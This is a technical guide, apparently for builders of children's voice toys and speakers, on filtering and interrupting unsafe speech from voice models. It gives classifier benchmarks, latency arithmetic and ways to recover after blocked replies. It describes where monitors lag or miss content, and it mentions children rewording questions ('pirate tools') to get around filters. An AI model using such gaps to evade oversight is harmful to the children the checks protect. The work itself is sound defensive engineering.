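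OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that checked the audio while the model was generating it and blocked the output if the voice didn't match the one the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI also built filters that detected and blocked music.

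This classifier's task was easier than a safety filter's because comparing a voice with a known sample doesn't require understanding words. OpenAI still relied on text to detect harmful language. It transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its existing moderation model on both transcripts, and blocked the output if either contained any.

A large audio-language model, which takes in sound as well as text, could in principle judge words and tone together. Ivry and Watanabe tested how well such models do this. They started with 100 safe conversations of three to ten turns, in synthetic speech. GPT-4o then rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in one of eight categories and at one of five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser produced the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This gave 24,000 conversations that each differed from a safe one in a single turn.

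Five people listened to a sample. They recognised 97% of the unsafe conversations on average, but also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe.

The models gave each conversation a safety score from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe measured how far the average score fell when a conversation contained an unsafe turn. They define sensitivity as the smallest fall across the five levels of severity. A model that can't tell the mildest unsafe conversations from safe ones would have a sensitivity of about 0.

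The best result came from Llama 3.1, a text-only model, which had a sensitivity of 0.457 when given an exact transcript. With a transcript from the large version of Whisper, its sensitivity fell to 0.282, although Whisper got only 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence often lies in very few words, so one small error can remove it. A low word error rate therefore doesn't prove that a second transcript is good enough for a filter, even when the voice is artificial and clear.

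Using audio models didn't solve the problem, as the three in the main test scored no higher than Llama did with Whisper's imperfect transcript. Audio Flamingo 3 reached 0.28 with the exact transcript, whether or not it also had the sound, but only 0.154 with the sound alone. Adding sound to the transcript barely improved Qwen2-Audio's score. MERaLiON did best with sound alone, at 0.23.

A second comparison included three other models:

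| Model | Transcript only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

Audio seemed to help Qwen2.5-Omni, but the margins of error overlap. MiniCPM's negative scores mean that it rated unsafe conversations as safer than the originals at at least one level of severity. In this comparison, MERaLiON did slightly better with the transcript than with the sound, the opposite of its result in the main test. These differences are too small and unstable to be a good basis for choosing a model for a toy.

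Audio was more useful for judging how serious a problem was. When the models had both the sound and the transcript, the average share of severity levels they put in the right order rose from about 54% to 71% for hate and from 61% to 76% for deception. This could help a system decide whether to change the subject or alert a parent.

To test whether tone matters by itself, Ivry and Watanabe reversed each 160-millisecond piece of the audio, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and the rise and fall in loudness. MERaLiON still responded to the altered sound, while Audio Flamingo's ability to detect unsafe turns hardly changed. Ivry and Watanabe conclude that tone is "measurable, but not automatically useful".

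The study probably understates what tone can add, because the unsafe turns were unsafe in their wording. It included few cases like a toy saying "Fine, go to bed then" in a hurt voice, where the words are harmless but the tone makes a child feel guilty. The speech was also artificial and in English. The models judged complete conversations, so the results don't show whether a model could keep up with a toy as it speaks.

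Changing the instructions given to a language model used as a filter changed its sensitivity by as much as 0.4, so a builder should repeat the tests each time the wording changes. Llama's sensitivity also differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. Ivry and Watanabe suggest limiting how much of the conversation the model sees and scoring one turn at a time. A toy could add a slower check of the whole conversation in the background.

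For now, a text filter with a good transcript is the most reliable way to judge spoken words. Audio classifiers are better suited to narrow tasks such as detecting a changed voice, a scream or unexpected music.

### Safety training

A model that rarely says anything unsafe leaves less for the filters to catch. Safety training on text seems to carry over to speech fairly well. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests for GPT-4o into speech, the model avoided unsafe answers in 100% of cases, compared with 99% in writing. It was also about as willing to answer harmless questions as it was in writing. But audio input can weaken a model's refusals, for example when the audio is noisy or someone interrupts.

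OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live gives more detailed results from two tests. One used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, and the other used artificial speech written to cover difficult cases under OpenAI's safety policies. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the larger of two versions, with the Advanced Voice model it replaced. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

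| Category | Real users: old model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Artificial: old model | Artificial: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
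| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

In the test with real users, GPT-Live-1 improved most on illicit behaviour. Its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a difference that OpenAI says is not statistically significant. The smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, scored 0.78 in that category, the same as its predecessor.

These scores don't show how often the model is unsafe in ordinary use. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, and it built the test with real users around cases where the old models had answered poorly. This selection tends to make a new model look better, because the old models are judged on their known failures. The lack of progress on emotional reliance is therefore more worrying.

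For a toy, the emotional reliance row may be the most important in the table. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, GPT-Live-1 gave a poor answer to 18 of every 100 difficult prompts from real users. Replies that encourage reliance are also harder to filter. If a filter missed 10% of unsafe replies about self-harm and 50% of those that encourage reliance, then for every 100 difficult prompts in each category, the child would hear 0.4 unsafe replies about self-harm (10% of 4) and 9 that encourage reliance (50% of 18). These miss rates are invented, but the example shows why a toy needs its own rules and tests for replies such as "Please don't leave me".

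OpenAI also had people try to provoke unsafe replies with the outside checks turned off, which tests the model's training alone. The testers covered childlike voices, scams, self-harm and distorted audio, among other things. Early rounds led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it reports that later rounds confirmed the fixes. It gives no figures for childlike voices, so a toy maker would have to measure how safely the model responds to them.

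ChatGPT's checks during the conversation can interrupt the model, steer it towards a safer answer, play a safety message, show support resources or end the call. Separate monitors watch for conversations about biological and chemical weapons and can also end the call. OpenAI designed these checks to be "on par" with those for text, but the card doesn't report their miss rate, false-alarm rate or how many words a user hears before they act.

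A toy built on GPT-Live may not have the same protection as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* makes the developer's own application responsible for running checks and sending corrections. The model may also change. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, and the results in that card apply to that version instead of the table above.

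### Is there time to check a full-duplex model?

Transcript checks work because a model normally produces words faster than the toy speaks them. Generating speech ahead of time is less useful in a full-duplex model, because what it says next may depend on a sound the child makes now. If it generated ten seconds of speech in advance, it would have to discard most of it whenever the child interrupted.

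In the extreme case, the model generates speech exactly as fast as the toy plays it. If a piece has *c* characters, the toy speaks *p* characters a second and a check takes *d* seconds, then by the time of the verdict the child has heard:

c + p × d

With 20-character pieces and a 0.3-second check, the child hears 24.5 characters before the first verdict, which is the whole first piece and the start of the next. With 100-character pieces, the child would hear about 105, compared with 38 in the earlier example. Smaller pieces reduce the damage, but the verdict always comes after the child has heard the words being checked.

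The real lead of generation over playback is probably somewhat longer. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* mentions that the server can finish generating while the player still has a second of audio waiting. If generation always ran one second ahead, a 0.3-second check would finish 0.7 seconds before each piece stopped playing, and the child would hear about half of an unsafe 20-character piece. But the one-second figure is only an example in a guide, so a builder has to measure the lead on the actual device and network.

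For most applications, OpenAI recommends letting the conversation continue while a small, fast model checks the transcripts. If it finds a problem, the developer's server sends GPT-Live an instruction, for example to stop speaking and briefly refuse. The instruction can interrupt GPT-Live mid-sentence.

If the application has to check speech before anyone hears it, OpenAI describes a stricter method:

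1. The developer's program collects the model's audio in a buffer and looks for pauses that divide it into segments.
2. It waits for the transcript of each segment and checks it.
3. If the segment passes, the program plays the original audio.
4. If the segment fails, the transcript is missing or the check takes too long, the program discards the audio and plays a safe replacement.
5. If the user interrupts, the program empties the buffer and ignores any approval that arrives late.

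Step 4 would also stop some replies like the one in *Bug Report*, where the audio continued without a transcript. A segment whose transcript contains only the first half of a sentence might still pass, so the program would also need to compare the lengths of the text and the audio.

The developer has to write most of this. GPT-Live doesn't detect pauses in its own speech for this purpose or mark the end of a reply, so a program that checks whole replies has to guess whether a pause is the end or the model is still processing. Matching the text to the sound also takes some work because, according to OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, the audio on the main WebSocket connection has no time stamps. A second connection, called a sideband, gives the developer's server a copy of the audio with time stamps, but it can't control what the toy plays.

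Holding the audio back also makes full duplex much less attractive. If the model has no lead, a 20-character piece must be held back for 1.6 seconds, and the 37-character sentence about the kitchen drawer for 2.8 seconds. In a chained pipeline, the same two pieces need 0.7 and 1.1 seconds. The checks never get ahead, so every slow one causes a silence. Each "mhmm" the model uses to show it is listening would also arrive long after the words it responds to.

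The delay can also cause the model to misinterpret silence. Suppose the model generates the question "Which card do you want?" and the toy plays it 2.8 seconds later. While the child is still listening to the question, the model may interpret the child's silence as shyness and generate a hint. The toy then plays the hint while the child is answering.

Speech that the filter discards remains in GPT-Live's memory of the conversation. If the filter removes "It's in the kitchen drawer" and the child asks again, the model may reply, "Like I said, the drawer!" The filter then has to catch the answer again in a form that looks more harmless. OpenAI's older Realtime interface offers a cleaner solution by letting developers delete messages from the conversation.

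Checking only the answers to difficult questions isn't enough either. GPT-Live can pass these questions to a separate text model, and a filter can check the answer before it reaches GPT-Live. But OpenAI warns that holding back the answer does not stop GPT-Live from talking while it waits. GPT-Live may also put the approved answer in its own words.

Builders considering other speech-to-speech services, such as Google's Gemini Live API or Amazon's Nova Sonic, need to know the same things about each: how far the transcript runs ahead of the sound, whether the service marks the end of a reply, and whether the device can hold the audio. A provider's content filter is useful, but builders also need to know whether it acts before or after the child hears the words.

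### When a chained pipeline is safer

A chained pipeline is the safer choice when every sentence must pass a check before anyone hears it, as in a toy for five-year-olds or a speaker that reminds someone to take medicine. OpenAI also recommends chained designs for work that involves many approvals.

The main drawback of a chained design is a less natural conversation. OpenAI said it moved ChatGPT's voice feature away from one because responses were "slow and stilted" and information could get lost between the models. The model in a chained design gets no signal that a child is crying unless another program detects it, and it depends on a separate program to decide when the child has finished speaking.

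That last weakness could matter a lot for small children. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80% when it switched from earlier turn-based systems to GPT-Live-1. The figure comes from a customer's early test, reported in OpenAI's own announcement, and the learners may have been adults. Still, a toy that waits while a child thinks is more pleasant and less likely to answer half a question. A talk button offers some of the same benefit at almost no cost.

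A chained pipeline also takes more work to build. Another customer quoted in the announcement said replacing a chained system with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code. A toy company would save less, because it would have to write the buffer, the pause detector and the code to recover from blocked speech.

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the GPT-Live-1 voice model. At that rate, a toy that a child uses for half an hour a day would cost about $45 a month to run, plus the cost of the filter and any text model that answers harder questions. A company that sells the toy without a subscription couldn't afford this for long.

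Builders can also combine the two designs. OpenAI's voice-agent kit lets developers set a speech-to-speech model to answer in text only. The model receives the child's audio directly, so it doesn't rely on a separate recogniser to distinguish "matches" from "patches", and it may detect that the child sounds upset. A filter then checks the written reply, and an ordinary synthesiser converts it to speech.

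The hold-back figures in this table are for the first 20 characters of a reply, with the speeds used above:

| Design | What the filter checks | Hold-back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained pipeline | The text that the synthesiser will speak | 0.7 s | The model can't hear the child's tone |
| Audio in, text out | The text that the synthesiser will speak | 0.7 s | The voice is less expressive |
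| Speech-to-speech, taking turns | A transcript that may differ from the sound | 0.7 s | The builder must detect mismatches |
| Full duplex | A transcript that may differ from the sound | Up to 1.6 s | Holding back the audio disrupts the timing |

With audio in and text out, the builder still needs a transcript of the child's words to detect disclosures and to keep a log.

For the plush toy, either of the first two designs would be a good choice. The second is worth the extra testing if the toy is for three- and four-year-olds, because speech recognisers make mistakes most often with children of that age. For an adult's smart speaker, a speech-to-speech model with frequent transcript checks may be acceptable, because an adult who hears half an unsafe sentence is in less danger than a small child. The builder could still send questions about medicines through a chained path, though those answers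 would take a little longer.

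## Stopping an unsafe reply without a screen

If a filter rejects a reply that the toy has already begun to speak, the builder's program has five jobs:

1. Stop the model from generating more of the reply.
2. Clear the audio that is waiting on the toy.
3. Play something in its place.
4. Correct the model's record of the conversation.
5. Continue, change the subject or end the session.

A toy that checks each sentence before speaking it will rarely have to stop mid-sentence. It still needs a way to do so, because a slower second filter may reject a sentence that the first one approved, or a parent may press the stop button.

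### Audio that is already on the toy

Stopping the server doesn't silence the toy, because the server sends audio faster than the toy plays it. WorkAdventure's *Realtime API interrupting the model* gives the example of a listener who interrupts the opening of Cinderella and asks the bot to repeat its last sentence. The bot answers, "And they lived happily ever after," because it had already sent the whole story.

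The amount of speech left on the toy is easy to estimate. If the model generates *g* characters a second, the toy speaks *p* characters a second and the filter reacts after *t* seconds:

unplayed speech = t × (g/p − 1) seconds

At the speeds used earlier (45 characters a second for generating text and 15 for speaking it), the toy still has 5 seconds of speech to play when the first verdict arrives after 2.5 seconds. That is enough for two more sentences the length of "You could look in the kitchen drawer."

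If the verdict arrives after 6.7 seconds, the server has already finished generating a 300-character reply, and the toy has 13 seconds of it left to play. If the program then sends `response.cancel`, the server returns an error because there is nothing to cancel. OpenAI says this error doesn't affect the session, but a badly written program might stop at the error and never clear the remaining audio.

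How to clear buffered audio depends on the connection. With WebRTC, or with SIP, which carries phone calls, the program sends `response.cancel` and then `output_audio_buffer.clear` to empty the server's buffer. If the program cleared the buffer first, the model could add more audio before the response was cancelled. With a WebSocket, the toy has to empty its own buffer, for example when OpenAI's voice-agent kit sends an `audio_interrupted` event.

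Some pieces of the rejected reply may still be travelling over the network when the toy empties its buffer. If the toy accepts them, the child hears a stray "...drawer" a moment after the interruption. *Using interrupt to clear buffered audio*, from the telephone company 46elks, describes an interrupt message that clears the buffer and makes the system ignore all further audio until the program announces that it is sending again. A toy could do the same, or it could label each piece with the number of its reply and discard any piece from a cancelled reply.

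The safest order is for the toy to mute its loudspeaker first, which doesn't depend on the server, and then to cancel and clear.

### Correcting the record

After an interruption, the model's record may still contain words that the child never heard. OpenAI's `conversation.item.truncate` event corrects this. The program identifies the reply and gives the number of milliseconds that the toy played, for example 2,500, and the server removes the audio after that point. The program must count the audio that the loudspeaker played, because counting the audio that the toy received would leave five seconds in the record that nobody heard. Microsoft offers the same interface and says that the server returns an error if the number is greater than the length of the audio.

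Truncation also deletes the server's transcript of the reply instead of shortening it, so that the model doesn't rely on text the child hasn't heard. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer was surprised by this and had expected to get back roughly the words the user had heard.

Truncation deletes the transcript of the reply that a parent or an investigator will ask about, so the program should save each piece of transcript, as it arrives, to a separate log that truncation doesn't affect. It should also save the reply's audio, the point where playback stopped, the filter's verdict and whatever the toy played instead. To find out which words the child heard, the company can run a speech recogniser on the saved audio up to the point where playback stopped.

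Truncation is meant for users who interrupt, and it isn't always the best choice after an unsafe reply. Suppose the toy says "You could look in the kitchen drawer" before it stops, and the child asks, "Which one?" The truncated record still contains that sentence, so the model may answer, "The top one!" The program can remove the whole reply with `conversation.item.delete`, but then the model lacks the context to interpret "Which one?"

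A better solution is to delete the reply and add a short system message, which the interface accepts at any point in a conversation. The message could include the fact that the toy stopped a reply about where to find matches, what the toy played instead, and an instruction that the subject should not be discussed further. Without this message, the model has no information about a recording that the toy played from its own memory.

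Other services may not offer all these tools. Pydantic, whose software connects to several speech models, treats cancelling a reply and truncating it to the point the user heard as separate features. GPT-Live keeps discarded speech in its memory, as described in the previous section. A program could close the session and open a new one with a corrected history. According to OpenAI's *Live conversations*, a new session accepts up to 128 text messages and 8,192 tokens. The child would probably notice a pause, and the new session would have no record of the child's earlier tone of voice.

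### When the refusal is the frightening part

In November 2026, TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* reported that a toy for children as young as three had said "I can't help with killing you" when asked how babies are made. The toy is a plush rabbit sold in the UK as My Baby Bunny for £75. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the toy said this to an adult BBC Wales reporter who was testing it, not to a child.

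*AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026) describes a reporter's conversation with an AI stuffed rabbit. At first the rabbit explained where babies come from and what sperm is, but when the reporter asked what happens when a sperm meets an egg, it replied, "I can't help with explicit sexual details." She asked what "sexual" meant. The rabbit said it was really sorry she was feeling this way and added, "I can't help with killing you." Its next advice was to ring the emergency services and keep her distance from dangerous objects. The rabbit apologised after the reporter pointed out that she had never mentioned self-harm.

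The toy seems to have misheard her, but nobody has confirmed this. The BBC couldn't find out who makes the rabbit, so it had nobody to ask. The mistake could have occurred in the speech recogniser, the model or a separate filter. Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben*, reports that the BBC also had families try the rabbit and a second toy, and that the children heard nothing dangerous.

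Both refusals were badly worded for a small child. The first contained the word "sexual", which any curious child would ask about. The second was a crisis message for an adult. A three-year-old who hears a favourite toy rabbit talk about "killing you" may well take it as a threat, and can't do much with advice to call the emergency services. The toy apologised only because the reporter corrected it, which a frightened child is unlikely to do.

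A prepared reply to a possible mention of self-harm is still a good idea, but some children who hear it will have said something else. A builder can test the wording by reading it after several sentences. "That sounds important. Let's tell a grown-up you trust" is a reasonable response to "I want to hurt myself", and it does no harm after "I want to hug myself" or "What does sexual mean?" The words "you trust" matter because the child may be afraid of one of the adults at home.

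Refusals about less serious subjects should be even plainer. They shouldn't name the forbidden subject, mention rules or suggest that the child did something wrong. In a Cambridge University study described in The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*, a five-year-old told a toy called Gabbo "I love you". Gabbo answered with a "friendly reminder" to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". An ordinary filter would pass this reply because it contains nothing unsafe.

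### Recorded or generated?

OpenAI's voice-agent kit is designed to have the model correct itself. When a guardrail stops a reply, the kit sends the model a developer-written hint explaining why. If there is no hint, it sends the guardrail's name, according to OpenAI. The replacement is newly generated speech, so the filter has to check it too. The model might also repeat the reason aloud, and a child who hears "I'm not allowed to tell you where the matches are" learns that there are matches to find.

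A developer can instead instruct the model to say an exact sentence, as OpenAI does in an example with the nursery rhyme "I'm a little teapot". The model will usually comply, but not always, and generating the speech still takes time. A recording stored on the toy starts immediately and always has the same words. The developer should record it in the toy's usual synthetic voice, because a sudden change of voice could itself be frightening.

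### What different listeners would make of it

There are four main kinds of replacement. The table compares them for three listeners, and its entries are judgements rather than test results.

| Replacement | A four-year-old | A teenager | A confused older person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Thinks the toy is broken or cross, and asks again | Guesses that a filter stepped in, and rewords the question | May not know whether the speaker heard, or may forget having asked |
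| A fixed phrase, such as "I can't talk about that one" | Accepts it at first, then learns to ignore it | Understands it, and may find it annoying | Understands it if it is short, but may ask again |
| A new topic, such as "Shall we find the duck cards?" | Usually goes along with it | Sees through it | May lose track of a question that mattered |
| A referral to an adult | Can follow it if a familiar adult is nearby | May not want a parent to know | May find "ask a grown-up" insulting; a named person works better |

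Silence is the worst choice for all three. It also may not last, because some sessions have an idle timeout that makes the model speak again.

For the plush toy, changing the subject is the best way to handle most blocked replies, since a child looking for the duck cards will probably forget about the matches. The toy should refer the child to an adult only for dangers and disclosures, so that the child keeps taking referrals seriously. Grem, the other toy in the BBC's test, also directed sensitive questions to adults, including one about how to run away from home.

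If the device only tells a child to speak to an adult, the adult may never hear about the problem. The University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards* quotes a researcher's concern that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of a grown-up. If the toy then responds badly, they may get no comfort from either. After a disclosure, the device should therefore alert a caregiver itself as well as asking the child to speak to one.

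A teenager should get a more direct answer. "I can't help with that, but I can tell you who can" is honest and lets the teenager decide whether to seek help. Changing the subject could be dangerous when an older person asks about their medication, because they may then guess the dose. A smart speaker could say, "I'm not sure about your tablets. Shall I ring Anna?" It should use the same words each time, since a person with memory problems may ask several times in an hour.

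### Whether to go on

The toy can continue the conversation after most blocked replies. If a harmless question drew a bad answer, the toy can change the subject. If the child returns to the same danger, a referral makes more sense than another distraction. After a possible disclosure of self-harm, the toy should use prepared replies on sensitive subjects for the rest of the session. Otherwise, it could repeat the failure of Bondu, a toy that gave guidance about household chemicals one exchange after a self-harm alert.

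Sometimes the program can redirect the model without interrupting it. *How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026) describes a second, more capable model that reads the user's last ten turns while the conversation continues. If the second model finds a problem, it adds an instruction that the first model will follow in its next reply.

An observer suits problems that develop slowly, such as a bedtime story that is becoming too frightening, but it can't stop the sentence the child is hearing now. Parmelee's example is for a taxi company's support line, and two of its settings would need changing for a toy. The observer checks only what the user says, so it would miss unsafe content that the toy introduces. It also adds each type of instruction only once per session, but a child may return to a subject half an hour later, when the model has started to drift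 again.

Ending the session should be a last resort, for example when the filter keeps rejecting replies or has stopped working. Schoolbag's *I used an AI toy with my child* describes a video of a six-year-old in China who cried while saying goodbye to an AI toy that was about to stop working. A toy that cuts out after a question could leave a child thinking the question broke it. A familiar closing routine, such as the same short song every evening, would keep the ending from seeming like a punishment. The toy should never end the session straight after a disclosure.

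### Doing without a display

A chatbot on a phone can show a crisis number, a warning, its sources, a report button and a notice that it has removed a reply. A screenless device has to provide these in other ways:

| On a screen | Speech | Light or button | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis number | Read slowly, repeat, offer to call | A button that calls a chosen person | Keeps the number for later |
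| Warning about mistakes | A few words, only when they matter | Little use | Full explanation during set-up |
| Sources | Name one source | Little use | Links |
| Report button | "That was wrong" | A button that saves the last exchange | Report from the transcript |
| Notice of a blocked reply | A short phrase | A light that means only this | An entry in the log |

Speech is the only substitute for a screen that reaches every listener at the right moment, but it is gone as soon as the device has said it. Someone in distress may not have a pen, and an eleven-digit phone number is hard to remember. If the device can make calls, asking "Shall I call them now?" is much more useful than reading out the number. Reading the number aloud to a teenager in a shared living room also tells everyone else there what the conversation was about. Sending it quietly to the teenager's phone would be better,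 if the device has permission.

If a smart speaker says "I can make mistakes" before every answer, people will soon stop listening to the warning. It should keep the warning for subjects such as medicines, where it can also briefly name a source, for example "According to the leaflet in the box..." An adult can check the source later, but a four-year-old can't, so the builder of a talking toy has to make sure beforehand that the source is reliable.

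Lights work best for alerting a caregiver across the room. A toy could keep an amber light on after blocking a reply, so that a parent knows to check the app but the child learns nothing from it. This only works if the toy doesn't also use amber for a low battery. Some people can't see a light, and a blanket can cover the toy, so a light should never be the only signal.

A physical report button may be the most valuable addition. A spoken command such as "That was wrong" depends on the same speech recogniser that may have caused the problem, while a button works even when the device mishears. Pressing it should save the last minute or so of the conversation, because a report containing only "bad answer, 4:15 pm" is hard to investigate. Small children will press the button for fun, so the company should use each press to mark the conversation for parents to review, rather than treat it as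 an emergency.

An app can show everything a screen would, but usually too late to help the child. The Cambridge researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family spaces, where parents can monitor what happens. An adult in the room can immediately explain that the toy was wrong, which a light or an app cannot do.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the plush toy gives 200 replies a day, almost all of them harmless, and its filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

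200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day

That makes 14 a week, or about 60 a month. In a play session with 20 replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The number of false alarms depends on whether the 1% rate applies to each sentence or to each reply. If the filter checks every sentence separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, a toy that speaks three sentences per reply will break off about six replies a day. A builder comparing filters should therefore check which rate was published. Even the per-reply rates in published tests are often higher than 1%. StreamGuard's 4.5% would mean nine false alarms a day, although that test used harmless replies chosen to look suspicious.

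Most interruptions would also be mistakes. If one reply a day is unsafe and the filter catches 95% of those, about two out of three interruptions would be false alarms. Children and parents would learn that interruptions are usually false alarms, making them less likely to react when a reply is actually unsafe.

The evidence on what people do after repeated interruptions is indirect. In the BBC's family trial, the parents were disappointed that Grem talked too much and the rabbit was slow, and one father said he wouldn't buy such a toy yet. Parents in the Cambridge study said children often struggled to talk with Gabbo, partly because it spoke over them. Neither measured false alarms, but both suggest that families have little patience with awkward conversation.

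After a false alarm, a small child will probably repeat the question or abandon the toy. An older child may reword the question until it works, and so learn how to get around the filter. If the settings allow it, an adult may turn off a filter that is too strict, and it then gives no protection.

Builders can make false alarms less disruptive as well as rarer. If the toy holds back its audio, it can ask the model for a second reply when the first one fails, and the child will notice only a longer pause. At the speeds used earlier, a new first sentence takes about 1.6 seconds to generate and check, which a recorded "Hmm, let me think" can mostly cover. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, they would both reject harmless replies only once in 10,000 questions, or once every 50 days. In practice, two replies to the same question often contain the same suspicious word, so the gain will be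 smaller.

If the filter rejects a sentence the toy hasn't started, the toy should finish the approved sentence it is speaking before changing the subject. Stopping at the end of a sentence sounds like part of the conversation. The toy should cut itself off mid-word only when the words it is speaking are unsafe.

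## Running the filter on the device or on a server

A toy can drop an unsafe sentence only if it receives the filter's result in time, which depends partly on where the filter runs. The filter can run on the toy's own chip, on a server, or partly on each. The chip in a cheap toy cannot run most kinds of filter.

### What the hardware can run

| | Toy microcontroller | Smart-speaker processor | Phone chip |
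|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ESP32-S3 | Four small ARM cores | Snapdragon 8 Elite |
| Speed | 2 cores at 240 MHz | 4 cores at 1–2 GHz | 8 cores at up to 4.3 GHz, plus an AI accelerator |
| Memory | 512 KB, plus up to 16 MB | 0.5–2 GB | 12–16 GB |
| Power in use | 0.3–1 W with Wi-Fi on | 2–4 W for the whole speaker | 5 W or more under load |
| What it can run | Wake word, word list, tiny classifier | Also a small classifier, perhaps a very small guard model | Also a small language model |

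The microcontroller's speed and memory figures come from Espressif's data sheet, *ESP32-S3-WROOM-1 ESP32-S3-WROOM-1U*. The power figures and most of the others are rough typical values.

Audio quickly uses up the microcontroller's memory. Speech at 24,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample takes 48 KB a second, so the five seconds of unplayed speech in the previous section's example would fill 240 KB. A list of a thousand words, at about ten bytes each, needs only 10 KB.

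Power draw also matters in a toy. A 2,000 mAh battery holds about 7.4 watt-hours, enough to run a 0.5-watt device for about 15 hours or a 5-watt device for about an hour and a half. The 5-watt device would also get warm inside the toy's stuffing.

### How much memory a guard model needs

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Its parameters need:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

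Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which they call quantization. A model with 0.6 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 0.6 × 4 / 8 = 0.3 GB. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the filter of that name comes in three sizes, which would need:

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
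| 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB | A smart speaker with 1 GB or more |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | A phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | A high-end phone |

Even the smallest version needs about 19 times the microcontroller's 16 MB. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that filled all 16 MB would have 32 million parameters.

The model also needs working memory, because it stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation. A model of this size might have 28 layers and store 2,048 two-byte numbers in each, or about 115 KB per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens, or a little over four minutes of speech, take up 115 MB. The model would be hard to run on a speaker with 512 MB of memory, because the operating system and audio software need memory too.

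A guard model can use much more memory than the formula predicts. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained guard models to watch an AI agent that operates a phone, and ran them on a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. The formula gives 1 GB for their model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits, but the program used 3.67 GiB (3.9 GB) in the test. It used 3.79 GiB at 8 bits, so halving the bits saved only 0.12 GiB. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, built on a different base, used only 1.10 GiB. A builder should therefore treat the formula as a minimum and measure the whole program on the actual device.

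The 2-billion-parameter model took a median of 4.7 seconds per check, slightly faster than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took 5.1 seconds over the network. Both are far too slow for speech. With a 4.7-second check, the device would hold back the first 20 characters of a reply for more than five seconds.

A speech filter should be much faster than this because it has less to do. The guards in the test processed screenshots and wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict. Training the model to give shorter reasons cut the average time at 4 bits from 6.3 to 5.1 seconds. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) similarly notes that many guard models on servers are slow because they have 7 to 70 billion parameters and write their verdicts as text, while small classifiers are much faster.

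Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a smart-speaker processor, but memory speed gives a rough minimum for how long a filter takes. The processor has to read all of a model's parameters from memory each time the model runs. If the speaker's memory delivers 3 GB a second, a 0.3 GB model needs at least 0.1 seconds per run, and a filter can check a whole sentence in one run. The arithmetic could take longer than the reading, so only a test on the speaker itself would show the actual time.

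### The case for a server

A server can run a larger filter, or several at once. The extra size helps only modestly. In tests by Kavumba and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 9.6% of unsafe replies with 0.6 billion parameters, 6.3% with 4 billion and 7.9% with 8 billion. More usefully for a toy, a large model can follow long, detailed rules about what suits a five-year-old.

The company can also correct a server filter for every toy within minutes. If children discover that bears like Kumma will discuss knives when asked about "pirate tools", the company can add a rule the same afternoon. But a bad update reaches every toy just as quickly. The company can reduce this risk by releasing each change to a small share of toys first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

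The third advantage of filtering on a server is that the company can keep a single log for all its devices. If the log shows the same odd reply in 40 homes, which any one family might hear once and forget, the company knows its filter has a gap. But the log also contains children's conversations, which the company has to protect.

### The case for the device

A filter on the device avoids a trip over the network, keeps recordings local and works offline. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes an Android service that, for privacy, checks images for nudity on the phone itself.

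For the plush toy, all three advantages mostly disappear because its language model runs on a server. The reply has to cross the network anyway, and a filter in the same data centre as the model adds almost no travel time. The toy has also already sent the child's recording outside the home. When the connection fails, the toy receives no new reply to check.

Running the filter on the device has real advantages if the device also recognises speech, writes replies and synthesises the voice itself. Such a device needs a phone-class chip, which the filter has to share with the programs for those three tasks. A language model with 4 billion parameters alone takes 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

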